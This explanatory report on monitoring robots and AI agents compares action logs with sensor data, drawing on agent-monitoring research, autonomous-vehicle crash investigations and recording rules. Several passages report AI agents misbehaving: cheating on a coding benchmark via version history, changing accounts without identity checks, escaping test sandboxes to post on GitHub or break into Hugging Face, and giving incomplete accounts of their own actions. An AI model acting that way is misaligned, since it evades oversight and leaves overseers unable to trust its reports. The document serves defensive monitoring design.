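The team tested this in simulation on two robots. They ran only the route planner on BenchMark Bot, a research system, and a demonstration of arm movements on Fetch, a commercial warehouse robot. To provoke failures, they replaced some values in recorded messages with extreme ones, such as −1 or the largest possible integer. They judged which runs were actually unsafe using safety rules they had written by hand from the robots' documentation. For example, Fetch's torso joint had to stay within set limits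 on speed, effort and position.

| Method | BenchMark Bot: violations found | BenchMark Bot: alarms that were false | Fetch: violations found | Fetch: alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor and memory use | 44% | 0% | 11% | 50% |
| Memcheck | 66% | 45% | 35% | 25% |
| SignalSeer | 100% | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| Crash detection | 44% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

SignalSeer found every violation on the research robot and half of those on Fetch, where a quarter of its alarms were false. Waiting for the software to crash would have caught only 6% of Fetch's violations. (Crash detection has no false alarms by definition, because the safety rules count every crash as a violation.)

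Katz and colleagues believe that SignalSeer missed so many violations on Fetch partly because the tools recorded how the software ran but not the data values it handled. A program can execute the same instructions to move a joint at a safe or a dangerous speed, with only a number changed, so the recordings could not show a speed violation. An action log that keeps the arguments of each command would show a commanded speed above the limit. The torso rule, however, concerns the joint's actual speed, effort and position, which the monitor would have to get from the joint's sensors.

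The hand-written rules were imperfect too. Some Memcheck alarms counted as false, but the researchers traced them to bad map values that could corrupt the software's memory without crashing it. One documented rule required at least five messages a second from a program designed to send only one, so they changed the rule. There was only one scenario per robot, so the percentages are weak evidence about other robots or other kinds of failure.

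Newer sequence models do better on software agents, at least in conditions like those they trained on. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses cases where no single step looks alarming. For example, an agent might find an internal file, move it to a workspace folder and later create a public link to that folder. DreamGuard keeps a compact numerical summary of the run, updates it at every step, and predicts how the next action would change it. From this prediction it estimates the immediate danger and the risk building up over the run. It also learns from runs in which people have labelled the hazardous steps, which the simple model of healthy trips does not.

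On held-out runs from its training benchmark, DreamGuard flagged 96.3% of unsafe runs and 3.7% of safe ones. Both percentages are multiples of 1/27 for every monitor compared in this test, which suggests that the test included only a few dozen runs. DreamGuard intervened an average of 3.6 steps before the first hazardous action. On three other benchmarks, with the same alarm thresholds, DreamGuard flagged 74% to 77% of unsafe runs and 10% to 29% of safe ones. Lin and colleagues suggest adjusting the thresholds with data from the environment where the monitor will run.

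Each check took about 25 milliseconds, compared with 5 to 7 seconds for GuardAgent, a monitor that uses a language model to reason about the step. If the warehouse robot keeps driving at 1.2 m/s during the check, it travels about 3 centimetres before the check finishes, compared with at least 6 metres with GuardAgent.

### Language models that judge a trace

Some instructions, such as "do not give subjective recommendations", are hard to turn into an exact test. A language model can read the whole trace (the sequence of messages, tool calls and results) and judge whether the agent followed its instructions. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) built such a tool, AgentPex, in *Willful Disobedience*.

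AgentPex first converts the trace to a standard format. A language model then extracts checkable rules from the agent's instructions and tool descriptions. For an airline service agent, this produced 68 rules about what the agent may write and 36 about the order of its work. Several evaluators, also language models, compare the trace with different groups of rules and score each from 0 to 100. The overall score cannot exceed the lowest score on a critical check, so high scores on other checks cannot make up for a serious failure.

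The researchers tested AgentPex on 424 simulated customer service conversations from τ²-bench, a benchmark that checks whether the agent leaves the company's database in the correct state and tells the customer the right things. They measured how well one evaluator's score separated failed tasks from successful ones. The area under the curve was 0.68, which means that a randomly chosen failed conversation scores lower than a randomly chosen successful one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With an alarm for every score below 65, the evaluator flagged 48% of the failures.

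The monitor was much better at finding broken procedures. Of 58 conversations in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved a perfect result, 48 contained at least one violation. Most of the violations across that model's conversations were trivial, such as writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. Some violations by other models were serious, such as the seven times o4-mini changed accounts without the required identity check. People reviewed 13 of the violations by hand, and all were real. The agents tested date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may break different rules.

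Sharma and colleagues recommend grouping violations by severity. Otherwise, reports of every style violation would soon make the missing identity checks hard to find. An AgentPex evaluation cost about two cents and took 139 seconds on average, so AgentPex is better suited to reviewing a finished run than to checking each action before it happens.

A judge can also miss misconduct that nobody has described to it. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to judge a coding agent that had looked up the correct answer in a project's version history. The judge called this "a routine investigation step" and recognised the cheating only after the researchers gave it a report of the problem.

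Their own tool, Hodoscope, leaves that judgement to a person. It summarises each action, groups similar actions, and highlights those that are far more common in one set of runs than in another. This led the researchers to a previously unknown flaw in Commit0, a coding benchmark where agents could copy answers from the version history. After the maintainers closed the loophole, one model's score fell from 50% to 18.8%. In three tests, a reviewer following Hodoscope's suggestions would have found the first confirmed case within about four actions on average. A random search would have taken 6 to 23 times as much reading. But Hodoscope won't highlight cheating that is equally common in every set of runs.

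### Current practice at OpenAI

AI companies now monitor whole sequences of actions as well as individual requests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes failures during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The company paused access, added monitoring of complete action sequences along with other safeguards, and restored limited access.

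The Indian Express' *OpenAI briefly hit pause on a powerful AI model* describes an incident in which staff told the model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model spent more than an hour finding a way around the restrictions of its test environment, then posted the results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. OpenAI concluded from its incidents that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. A separate monitor now assesses the whole sequence and ends the session if the model tries to get past a safety boundary.

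By October the system had several layers, which OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists as probes of the model's internal activity, a reviewing model, an investigative agent, automated investigation and a human response. The probes measure activity that an action log doesn't record. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the reviewing models examine both reasoning and tool use, while the investigative agents can read the full transcript before deciding whether to involve a person. The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) runs for OpenAI's most advanced models, as well as evaluations and internal use of its coding agent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes using monitoring together with isolated environments and safeguards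 that block actions.

Business Today also reports two detection delays. OpenAI replayed the record of an earlier incident in which its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The new system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents had reached Hugging Face's systems in the original incident. The designers already knew about this attack, so the replay is weaker evidence than a live incident in September, when a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. The monitor flagged that incident within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Such delays leave time to stop a long-running software agent, but they are too long for the warehouse robot, which covers its stopping distance in 0.8 seconds.

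### Complete logs and correct results

All three designs fail if actions are missing from the log. Ferrando points out that a monitor cannot check a tool call that bypasses the logging software. Even a filter that removes routine entries can change the meaning of a rule. Suppose a robot may start a drive only if its approval is among the last six entries. If the filter drops ten diagnostic messages, an old approval may move back into the last six.

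The agent's own account can't fill these gaps. The Indian Express describes another incident in which OpenAI's model tried to reach other models' private solutions through the evaluation system and mentioned only a few isolated steps of the attempt. A model's statement that a supervisor approved an action doesn't prove the approval either, so that log entry should come from the approval system.

Numbering the log entries lets a monitor detect some losses. If entry 57 arrives right after entry 55, for example, an entry is missing. When such a gap occurs, Ferrando's software marks the monitor as out of step so that it doesn't keep basing decisions on an outdated history. Numbering can't reveal actions that were never logged. To find those, engineers can compare the log with an independent record, such as the motor controller's own count of commands.

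An agent that can edit the log can hide what it did. Ferrando's framework limits the data that each monitor receives, but it does not protect against malicious code running in the same process. It is safer to send each entry immediately to a separate computer where the agent has no permission to change or delete anything. Engineers can also store with each entry a digital fingerprint calculated from its contents and the previous fingerprint. Changing an old entry then breaks the chain of fingerprints, which engineers can detect if they keep a copy of the latest fingerprint where the attacker cannot reach it. The chain cannot detect an entry that was false when the software wrote it, such as "succeeded" logged by a robot whose wheels were spinning in place.

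Software agents need a separate check of the result too. In one of the AgentPex conversations, an airline agent cancelled two duplicate bookings and told the customer that it had succeeded. This was true, but the agent had not looked up the bookings again, although the plan that AgentPex derived for the task required it to. Sharma and colleagues note that tool calls can fail without an error message or return outdated results. They also found that a trace does not reliably reveal a wrong final database state. τ²-bench compares the database itself with the correct result, and this comparison showed that their evaluator had missed 52% of the failed tasks.

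## Robot and vehicle failures that the action log does not show

When an autonomous car fails on a public road, investigators have no database of the correct outcome to check against, so they have to reconstruct what happened from cameras, wheel sensors and the software's records. Their reports on cars run by Cruise, Uber and Waymo are detailed enough to infer what data a monitor limited to commands, decisions and approvals would have received. In all three cases, the log would have looked normal while there was still time to act. A laboratory study of a water system measured how much physical data can add.

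### Cruise: the right response to the wrong collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car also hit her, stopped for an instant, and then drove on with her trapped underneath. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause and filed the firm's analysis with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024). The table compares Exponent's timeline with a reconstruction of what a log of the software's decisions would contain.

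| Time from impact | Reconstructed log | Sensor and vehicle data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Side collision detected, pull over | Front bumper hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 s | No entry | Anti-lock braking event as the left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | No entry | Car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | Pullover begins | Car moves again, with her lower legs in view of the left side camera |
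| 3.8 s | No entry | Traction control event as her body resists the car's motion |
| 5.8 s | Degraded mode, stop | Left rear wheel's rotation no longer matches the other wheels' |
| 8.8 s | Stopped | Car comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) |

The response of Cruise's software to a collision depended partly on the point of impact. The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a pedestrian, but after a side collision it pulled over to get out of traffic. The software worked out the point of impact from the positions tracked just before contact. By then the front of the car hid most of the pedestrian from the laser sensors. They could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car.

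A map error made things worse. The car had stopped in the outermost lane, where a pullover was supposed to end. But the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the position and moved the car on.

A rule monitor reading this log would have detected a side collision followed by the correct response to one. Cruise's software treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a pedestrian, so a traffic cone hitting the side of the car could have produced the same entries for the first 5.8 seconds. By the identical-log test, no monitor of those entries could have distinguished the cone from the trapped woman.

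The entry at 5.8 seconds is also ambiguous, because Cruise used degraded modes for malfunctions and a faulty wheel sensor might have triggered the same mode. The stop still helped. Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the car might otherwise have dragged the pedestrian for up to 100 feet.

The physical data contained earlier signs. The anti-lock braking event came 1.6 seconds before the car moved off again, and the side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the impact to the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but didn't classify or track them, and no part of it interpreted the sensor readings as a person under the car. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash.

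An anti-lock event alone is weak evidence, because hard braking on a wet road can also cause one. It is much stronger evidence if a pedestrian has just disappeared from tracking beside the car. The Cruise car had first tracked this pedestrian 38 seconds before hitting her, and one of its cameras captured the Nissan's impact. Koopman argues that, given this history, the car should have stayed still until remote staff approved further movement. It stood still for only about a twentieth of a second before moving again. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over, so the wait would have been short.

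The remote staff had better evidence than a log, but some of it was incomplete. The car sent them a three-second video that covered only the collision, so it did not show the dragging. According to Koopman, the remote staff seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately from the live connection, while Cruise's crisis team had to work it out for itself early the next morning.

Exponent concludes that the car might not have been able to avoid the pedestrian, and that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have. But Koopman points to Exponent's own calculation that braking 0.78 seconds before contact, when the pedestrian landed in the lane, would have prevented the collision. The car started braking 0.25 seconds before contact. In an action log, a brake command shortly before a collision would look like a prompt reaction. A monitor could tell that the command came about half a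 second late only if it knew when the pedestrian entered the lane.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 driving systems and describes a software update that would have kept the car stationary after the impact. The company estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A monitor trained on recorded failures would therefore have almost no examples of this type of failure.

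### Uber: the brake command that never came

If the software fails to give a command, the log has no entry to examine. On 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's driving system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the crash, but never slowed the car for her.

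At its speed, the car would cover roughly 100 metres in 5.6 seconds. The system limited braking to 7 m/s² and increased it gradually to avoid a jolt. Within those limits, the car needed about 41 metres to stop from 44 mph, less than half the distance at which its sensors detected the pedestrian.

The system didn't use that distance because it failed to predict that she would cross. It predicted an object's path from the object's class and earlier positions, but whenever the class changed, it stopped using the earlier positions. It classified the pedestrian first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and each change removed from the prediction the positions that showed her moving across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary, and it could predict that a bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane.

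The system determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. It was designed to then suppress braking for one second while it checked the hazard and calculated another path, or while the operator took over. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. At the impact speed of 39 mph, a car travels about 17 metres in one second.

The operator received no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

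A log of driving commands would show the car following its route and slowing gently. The car was doing 44 mph when it detected the pedestrian and 39 mph when it hit her. It was slowing for a right turn it had already planned, although the drop in speed might look like a reaction to her. The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip.

If the log had included every classification, a monitor could have raised an alarm when an object ahead kept changing class. Classifications are state estimates, so this monitor would already be using information from the sensors. Its designers would also have to find out how often harmless objects change class. If the log had also recorded the start of the braking delay, that entry would have appeared 1.2 seconds before impact. Exponent, in its analysis of the Cruise crash, put a driver's typical response time to an unexpected hazard at night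 at 2 to 3 seconds, so an alarm at that point would have been too late for most people.

Volvo had fitted the car with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which Uber deactivated while its own driving system was in control. The NTSB found that this removed a layer of protection, because Uber had not replaced all the functions it switched off.

Uber also had physical data about the operator. An inward-facing camera recorded her looking down for long periods, and her phone records show that she was streaming a television show. The company could have reviewed such recordings to check on its operators but rarely did. According to The Nation Thailand, the NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was visually distracted.

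After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it keeps an object's earlier positions when it reclassifies the object, and brakes as hard as its limits allow even when braking can only make a collision less severe. Uber also left Volvo's safety systems switched on, so the car has a separate braking system and no longer depends on a single program to recognise every hazard.

### Waymo: violations with a reason in the log

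In Texas, drivers approaching a school bus that has its stop signals on must stop and wait. During the 2025–26 school year, Waymo's driverless taxis in Austin repeatedly drove past such buses. Many slowed or stopped at first, then drove on while children could still be crossing.

The first official case began with a media report from Atlanta, which led the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, to open an evaluation in October 2025. Its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, lists that one report and none from the manufacturer. An email by Topka (2025), *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, shows that by 24 November the regulator was asking Waymo about a letter from Austin's school district that cited 19 documented incidents.

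Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains the software fault. Waymo's cars have a feature that stops them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After that, when a car was waiting for a school bus, the software could classify it as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would drive on to clear the road.

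If a self-driving car stops for a school bus and then moves before the bus's stop arm folds back, its log might contain the entries "yielding to school bus", "blocking priority vehicle", and "proceeding". Each decision follows from the one before, and the car appears to be making way for the priority vehicle. A monitor could catch the violation with a rule that a car waiting for a school bus may not move until the stop arm folds back. The monitor would need the stop arm's position, which the log contains only if the software records what it detects.

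Waymo found some of these failures itself. Its field monitoring detected the earliest known case, on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. In October, its engineers identified the behaviour while analysing a rise in cars passing buses with extended stop arms. The recall report doesn't specify which data the company used, but counting these cases requires information about the stop arm as well as the car's commands.

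An incident on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), reports that an empty Waymo car stopped for a bus that had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

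An approval in the log shows that somebody agreed to an action, but that person may have been wrong about the situation. Here the software was uncertain, stopped, asked a person and followed the answer, as a careful system should. A monitor that checks for human approval would find it in the log. The log would look the same if the bus's signals had been off and the assistant had been right.

The independent evidence was video from the bus's external cameras, some of which photograph vehicles that pass while the stop arms are out. Like the warehouse's ceiling camera, these were outside the system's control. They also showed five ordinary passenger vehicles passing the bus during the same stop. Nobody was hurt.

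Bus cameras give an incomplete count because they cover only stops made by buses with working cameras. They also don't show why a car moved. Investigators need the car's own log for that, and in January it would have led them to the wrong answer the assistant in Michigan gave. The August release and the assistant's mistake caused failures that look much alike on bus video but need different repairs.

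Waymo finished installing its software fix in 3,067 vehicles on 17 November 2025. It reported 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions. According to the school district, five of the 19 incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated the software (Washington Times). More incidents followed in 2026, including one on 25 March that the NTSB added to its investigation (Talk1370, 2026).

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal review of whether the fix had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the review covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents occurred after the fix. NHTSA has not made a finding against Waymo, which says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is encouraging but weak evidence, because a car can pass a school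 bus without getting one, as happened in the first case that Waymo found itself.

### Measuring the gap on a water system

The road cases show that physical data can contain evidence missing from a log, but not how much that data would improve a monitor on average. Measuring the improvement requires running the same detector with and without physical data. Müller, Ziras and Heussen (2022) made this comparison in *Assessment of Cyber-Physical Intrusion Detection and Classification for Industrial Control Systems*, using recordings from a water-distribution testbed in which pumps and valves repeatedly fill and empty eight tanks.

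The recordings include normal operation, physical faults such as leaks and broken pumps, and three kinds of cyberattack. A denial-of-service attack disrupts communication, for example by flooding a device with traffic. In a man-in-the-middle attack, the attacker sits between two devices and can change their messages. A scanning attack probes the network to find out what is connected to it.

The researchers trained four types of classifier to label each second as normal or as one of the four kinds of problem. One version of each classifier used only network traffic, and the other also used the state of the physical process: tank pressures, water flows, and whether each pump was on and each valve was open. The researchers kept the last two events of each kind out of training, so that a classifier couldn't score well by recognising an event it had partly seen in training.

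They scored the results with F1, which combines missed detections and false alarms in one number:

F1 = TP / (TP + ½(FP + FN))

For physical faults, TP (true positives) is the number of fault seconds the classifier labels correctly, FP (false positives) is the number of other seconds it labels as faults, and FN (false negatives) is the number of fault seconds it labels as something else. F1 is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that never finds a fault.

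The best classifier was a support vector machine, a standard method that learns boundaries between groups of examples. With physical data, it correctly labelled 74 of the 123 fault seconds in the test and wrongly labelled 41 normal seconds as faults. Its F1 score for faults, which accounts for both missed faults and false alarms, was 0.62 with physical data and 0.00 without it.

| What happened | Seconds in the test | F1, network traffic only | F1, with physical data |
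|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 1,546 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Denial of service | 42 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Man in the middle | 142 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Physical fault | 123 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| Scanning | 2 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Average of the five scores | | 0.61 | 0.88 |

Physical faults account for nearly half of the improvement in the average, and man-in-the-middle attacks account for most of the rest. An attacker who changes messages can make the network traffic look harmless even when it doesn't match what the water is doing, and the physical data let the classifier detect the mismatch.

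Physical data can also help identify attacks that do not disturb the water. Müller and colleagues explain that if two attacks look similar on the network but only one disturbs the tanks, undisturbed tanks indicate the other. The scanning result cannot confirm this because the test contained only two seconds of scanning, and the rise from 0.80 to 1.00 reflects one fewer false alarm. Excluding scanning, the average still rises from 0.56 to 0.85.

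The result for faults also rests on little data. The 123 seconds come from only two events, and a different pair could have given a noticeably higher or lower score. The testbed is unusually regular, repeating the same cycle with little noise. Müller and colleagues note that a power network is harder to model because weather and customers' behaviour affect it. A warehouse where people and pallets move about all day is also harder to model.

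Network traffic is only a stand-in for an action log. It includes the type of each request and the values that devices send back. Some of these values may be sensor readings, so traffic can contain physical information that a log of commands lacks. This may be why some of the other classifiers found a few of the faults from traffic alone. But the traffic does not include approvals or reasons. The physical data also include the states of the pumps and valves, which one could partly infer from the commands in a good action log. Some of the measured gain might therefore disappear in a comparison with a full action log.

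The classifier with physical data still made many mistakes. It labelled 86 of the 1,546 normal seconds as an attack or a fault, or about 200 false alarms an hour if each of those seconds raised an alarm. Most of the mistakes lasted a single second, so the researchers tried giving each second the most common label from the last six seconds. On part of the test recording, this raised the F1 score for faults from 0.62 to 0.72 but doubled the average delay in detecting a fault from 3 to 6 seconds. A 6-second delay is short enough for a slow leak, but the Cruise car started moving again less than 2 seconds after the impact.

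How much the physical data helped depended on the classifier. With network traffic alone, all four types had average scores between 0.59 and 0.61. With physical data, two others reached 0.75 and 0.76, but the fourth rose only from 0.59 to 0.63. This classifier labels each second by comparing it with the most similar seconds in the training data. Its score for physical faults rose from 0.04 to 0.06, although it had the same pressure and flow readings as the classifier that reached 0.62 on those faults.

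## Choosing which physical data to record

A robot's sensors produce more data than is practical to keep, and most of it has no bearing on any hazard. An engineer can narrow the choice by deciding, for each hazard, which measured quantity, or signal, distinguishes a harmful run from a harmless one, how often to sample it, how closely the clocks must agree, and how long to keep the recording.

A clock error causes an error in a moving system's recorded position, and the faster the system moves, the larger that error is. At 1.2 m/s, a clock error of 0.1 s misplaces the warehouse robot by 12 cm, the distance it travels between samples at ten samples a second. The same clock error misplaces a car travelling at 30 m/s by 3 m, enough to show it on the wrong side of a stop line.

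### Three hazards of the warehouse robot

**Collision.** The signals are the laser distance to the nearest object and the robot's actual speed, together with the drive and stop commands. The robot's stopping distance of 0.95 m includes a safety margin of 20 cm. Suppose this margin has to absorb every timing error. If the robot and the object approach each other at speed u, the sensor takes f samples a second and the clocks differ by δ, the distance can be wrong by up to

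u × (1/f + δ).

For a rack, u is 1.2 m/s, so the sampling interval and the clock error can add up to 167 ms. Ten samples a second use 100 ms of this and leave 67 ms for the clocks. If a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, u rises to 2.8 m/s and the total falls to 71 ms. Ten samples a second are then too few, however good the clocks are. Thirty a second use 33 ms and leave 38 ms. (The robot also needs a longer stopping distance in this case, because the person keeps walking while it brakes.)

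An investigator will want to see when the person came into view. The robot takes 17 seconds to travel the 20 metres to the end wall, so a recording that starts 20 seconds before the event includes the whole approach. A scanner that measures 1,000 distances 30 times a second, at two bytes each, produces 60 kB/s, which comes to 1.2 MB for the 20 seconds and about 5 GB for a full day.

The signals for detecting wheel slip are the wheel speed and the laser distance to the end wall. When the wheels slip completely on the oil, the error in the robot's position estimate grows by 12 cm with every sample. After two samples it is 24 cm, just under the 25 cm that Nav2's example settings allow at the destination, so ten samples a second is just enough to detect a complete slip. If only a tenth of the wheels' rotation is lost to slipping, the error takes two seconds to reach 24 cm.

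Clock errors matter most while the robot is changing speed. At a steady 1.2 m/s, wheel and laser speed readings from slightly different moments still agree. But while the robot takes one second to reach that speed, a clock error of 0.1 s creates an apparent difference of 12 cm/s, the same as a 10% slip at full speed. To keep the false difference below 2 cm/s, the clocks have to agree to within 17 ms.

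An ordinary quartz clock can gain or lose 20 millionths of a second every second, or 1.7 seconds a day. At that rate, the error would reach the 17 ms limit in 14 minutes, so the devices need to synchronise their clocks regularly over the network. The recording should also state how uncertain the time is. The software monitoring design in *Agent-Native Telemetry* (He and Yu, 2026) includes a field for clock quality in every batch of records. Timestamps should give the moment of measurement. If a computer stamps a camera image when it arrives, 80 ms after it was taken, the robot appears almost 10 cm away from its true position even with perfect clocks.

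Slip may not cause a collision until much later, so the recording has to start no later than the last time the robot checked its position against something fixed. Recording two four-byte values and an eight-byte timestamp ten times a second takes only 14 MB a day, so the robot can record these signals continuously.

A pallet that falls from a forklift's forks 30 cm above the floor lands in a quarter of a second. A weight sensor in the forks shows the loss at the next sample, and the reading stays low afterwards, so ten samples a second are plenty to detect the drop. But if the shock of the landing lasts 10 ms, a sensor that takes an instantaneous reading every 100 ms has only a one in ten chance of catching any of it. Measuring the shape of the shock takes about 1,000 samples a second.

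The weight on the forks also disappears when the robot puts a pallet down on purpose, so the monitor needs a record of the command to lower them. If lowering takes two seconds, a load that disappears within the first second of lowering has probably fallen. A clock error of 0.2 s would rarely change that conclusion. How long to store the data depends on the customer, who may not open a damaged pallet for weeks.

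| Hazard | Signals, besides the commands | Samples per second | Clock error allowed | What to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | Laser scan, actual speed | 30 | 38 ms | 20 s before and 10 s after each event, until the time limit for injury claims |
| Wheel slip | Wheel speed, laser distance to a wall | 10 | 17 ms | Everything, for a month |
| Dropped load | Weight on the forks | 10 | 0.2 s | Everything, for three months |
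| | Vibration of the forks | 1,000 | 0.2 s | 10 s around each sudden loss of weight |

### Buffers and triggers

Cameras produce far more data than these small, continuous recordings. Uncompressed colour video at 1920 by 1080 pixels and 30 frames a second takes 1920 × 1080 × 3 × 30 bytes, or about 187 MB/s. An eight-hour shift would fill more than 5 TB. Compressing the video to 5 megabits a second reduces this to 18 GB but loses some detail, and a fleet of a hundred robots with one camera each would still produce nearly 2 TB per shift.

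Most systems therefore record summaries continuously and save detailed data only around a trigger. For example, a recorder may hold the last 20 seconds of data in temporary memory, continually overwriting the oldest part. When triggered, it copies those 20 seconds to permanent storage and keeps recording for a set time. He and Yu use the same approach for software diagnostics, which stay on the local machine unless a change of state or a broken rule triggers an upload.

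The weakness of this arrangement is that someone has to choose the trigger. Suppose the robot saves its video whenever its software estimates that an object is within the stopping distance. If the software fails to detect a person, it won't trigger a save, and the recorder will overwrite the video that would have shown the mistake. A trigger on failed trips wouldn't save anything about the oil either, because the software recorded that trip as a success. The archive therefore fills with hazards that the software recognised, and engineers who study only the archive will overestimate how well the software recognises hazards.

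Even when a trigger fires correctly, the recording can end too soon, as when a Cruise robotaxi sent remote staff three seconds of video that didn't show the car dragging a pedestrian.

A trigger based on a raw measurement, such as sudden deceleration, does not rely on the software's judgement, but it still needs a threshold. The conventional event data recorder in a car typically saves data only if a crash is severe enough to set off the airbags. Chen and Hynd point out in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (2025) that a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist may not reach this threshold. A more sensitive trigger, however, saves data from more harmless events. OICA and CLEPA, the carmakers' and suppliers' associations, say in *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) that sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger for lorries and buses that have to store detailed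 recordings for several months. They prefer to record collisions that the system detects and to use a second trigger as well.

The warehouse can use less strict triggers, because thirty seconds of compressed video and laser scans take about 20 MB, so even 100 false triggers a day would add only 2 GB. It can also use triggers from outside the robot, such as a button for workers or an alert from the ceiling camera. *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Perren, Balcombe and colleagues, 2022) recommends extra ways of finding events for driverless shuttles in Britain, because the vehicles' own event capture has limits.

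Saving short clips at random times also helps engineers estimate how many events are missing from the archive, because the clips come from all kinds of driving. However, if the robot saves 1% of its driving time at random, it will catch only about 1% of the brief events that its triggers miss.

### Crashes missing from Tesla's telemetry

NHTSA found a gap of this kind when it closed its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot driver assistance system in April 2024. It had reviewed 956 crashes and set aside 489 for insufficient data or other reasons. It concluded that Tesla was unaware of some crashes involving Autopilot, including severe ones.

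Tesla's crash data was incomplete for two reasons. A car could report a crash only if it had a mobile connection and its antenna had survived. Tesla also received data mainly about crashes that had set off an airbag or another explosive-driven restraint, and NHTSA found that airbags deployed in only 18% of police-reported crashes nationwide in 2021.

The missing crashes distort any safety rate based on this telemetry, because Tesla also used the telemetry to add up the fleet's mileage. If the data contain most of the miles but only some of the crashes, the crash rate per mile will be too low. If a company learned only of airbag crashes and its cars matched the national average, the true number of police-reported crashes would be 5.6 times the recorded number. Tesla's shortfall may be quite different, since it learned of some crashes in other ways and its cars may not match the average.

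Problems with Tesla's reports continued after 2024. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into crash reports the company had submitted months late. Tesla attributed the delay to a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed the fault.

### What recorders hold in practice

Robots that run on ROS 2 can save the messages their programs exchange in a file called a bag. Drive commands, laser scans and position estimates all travel as messages, so one bag can contain both the action log and the sensor data. The bag leaves out message streams that nobody selected and data that stays inside a device, such as motor current readings that the motor controller never publishes. The recorder also has a snapshot mode, which keeps recent messages in memory until another program triggers a save.

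Drones usually record more by default. PX4, an open-source autopilot, normally writes a flight log from the moment the motors are armed until they are disarmed. The log contains sensor readings, estimates of position and orientation, motor commands and text messages. If the memory card can't write data fast enough, PX4 also records the length of each gap, so an analyst can tell lost data from a period when little happened.

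A car's event data recorder holds much less. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) gives speed, braking and throttle position as examples of the data recorded. These data can show that a car braked late, but not how its software represented the road.

*The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed a recorder for robots that, like an aircraft's flight data recorder, would run continuously. It would store sensor data alongside the robot's internal state, including its decisions. In 2022, Winfield and colleagues published a draft open standard for such recorders in social robots. In the oily floor example, the recorder would store the log entry "succeeded" next to the laser readings that contradict it, but only if the laser was one of its inputs.

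### Recording duties in late 2026

The main rules differ in whether they require a list of events, physical measurements or both.

| Rule or standard | Position in December 2026 | Events or physical measurements |
|---|---|---|
| US event data recorder rule, 49 CFR Part 563 | In force, with stricter requirements from September 2028 | Physical measurements |
| UN Regulation 157, automated lane keeping | In force | Events |
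| Draft UN Regulation 185, automated driving systems | Open to objections until the end of January 2027 | Both |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | Events |
| ISO/IEC 24970, AI system logging | Voluntary standard, issued as a draft in 2025 | Events |

Part 563, the US rule on event data recorders in cars, originally required five seconds of data before a crash, at two samples a second. A car at 30 m/s moves 15 metres between samples. Research for NHTSA found that five-second recordings often miss the critical manoeuvre in crashes at intersections or where a car leaves the road. Uber's test car in Tempe detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, so a five-second recording would have missed the detection.

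In December 2024, NHTSA extended the recording requirement to 20 seconds at ten samples a second, or 20 times as many values. In May 2026, it postponed the September 2027 compliance deadline. A quarter of each large manufacturer's cars with a recorder must now comply from September 2028, half from 2029, three quarters from 2030 and all from September 2031.

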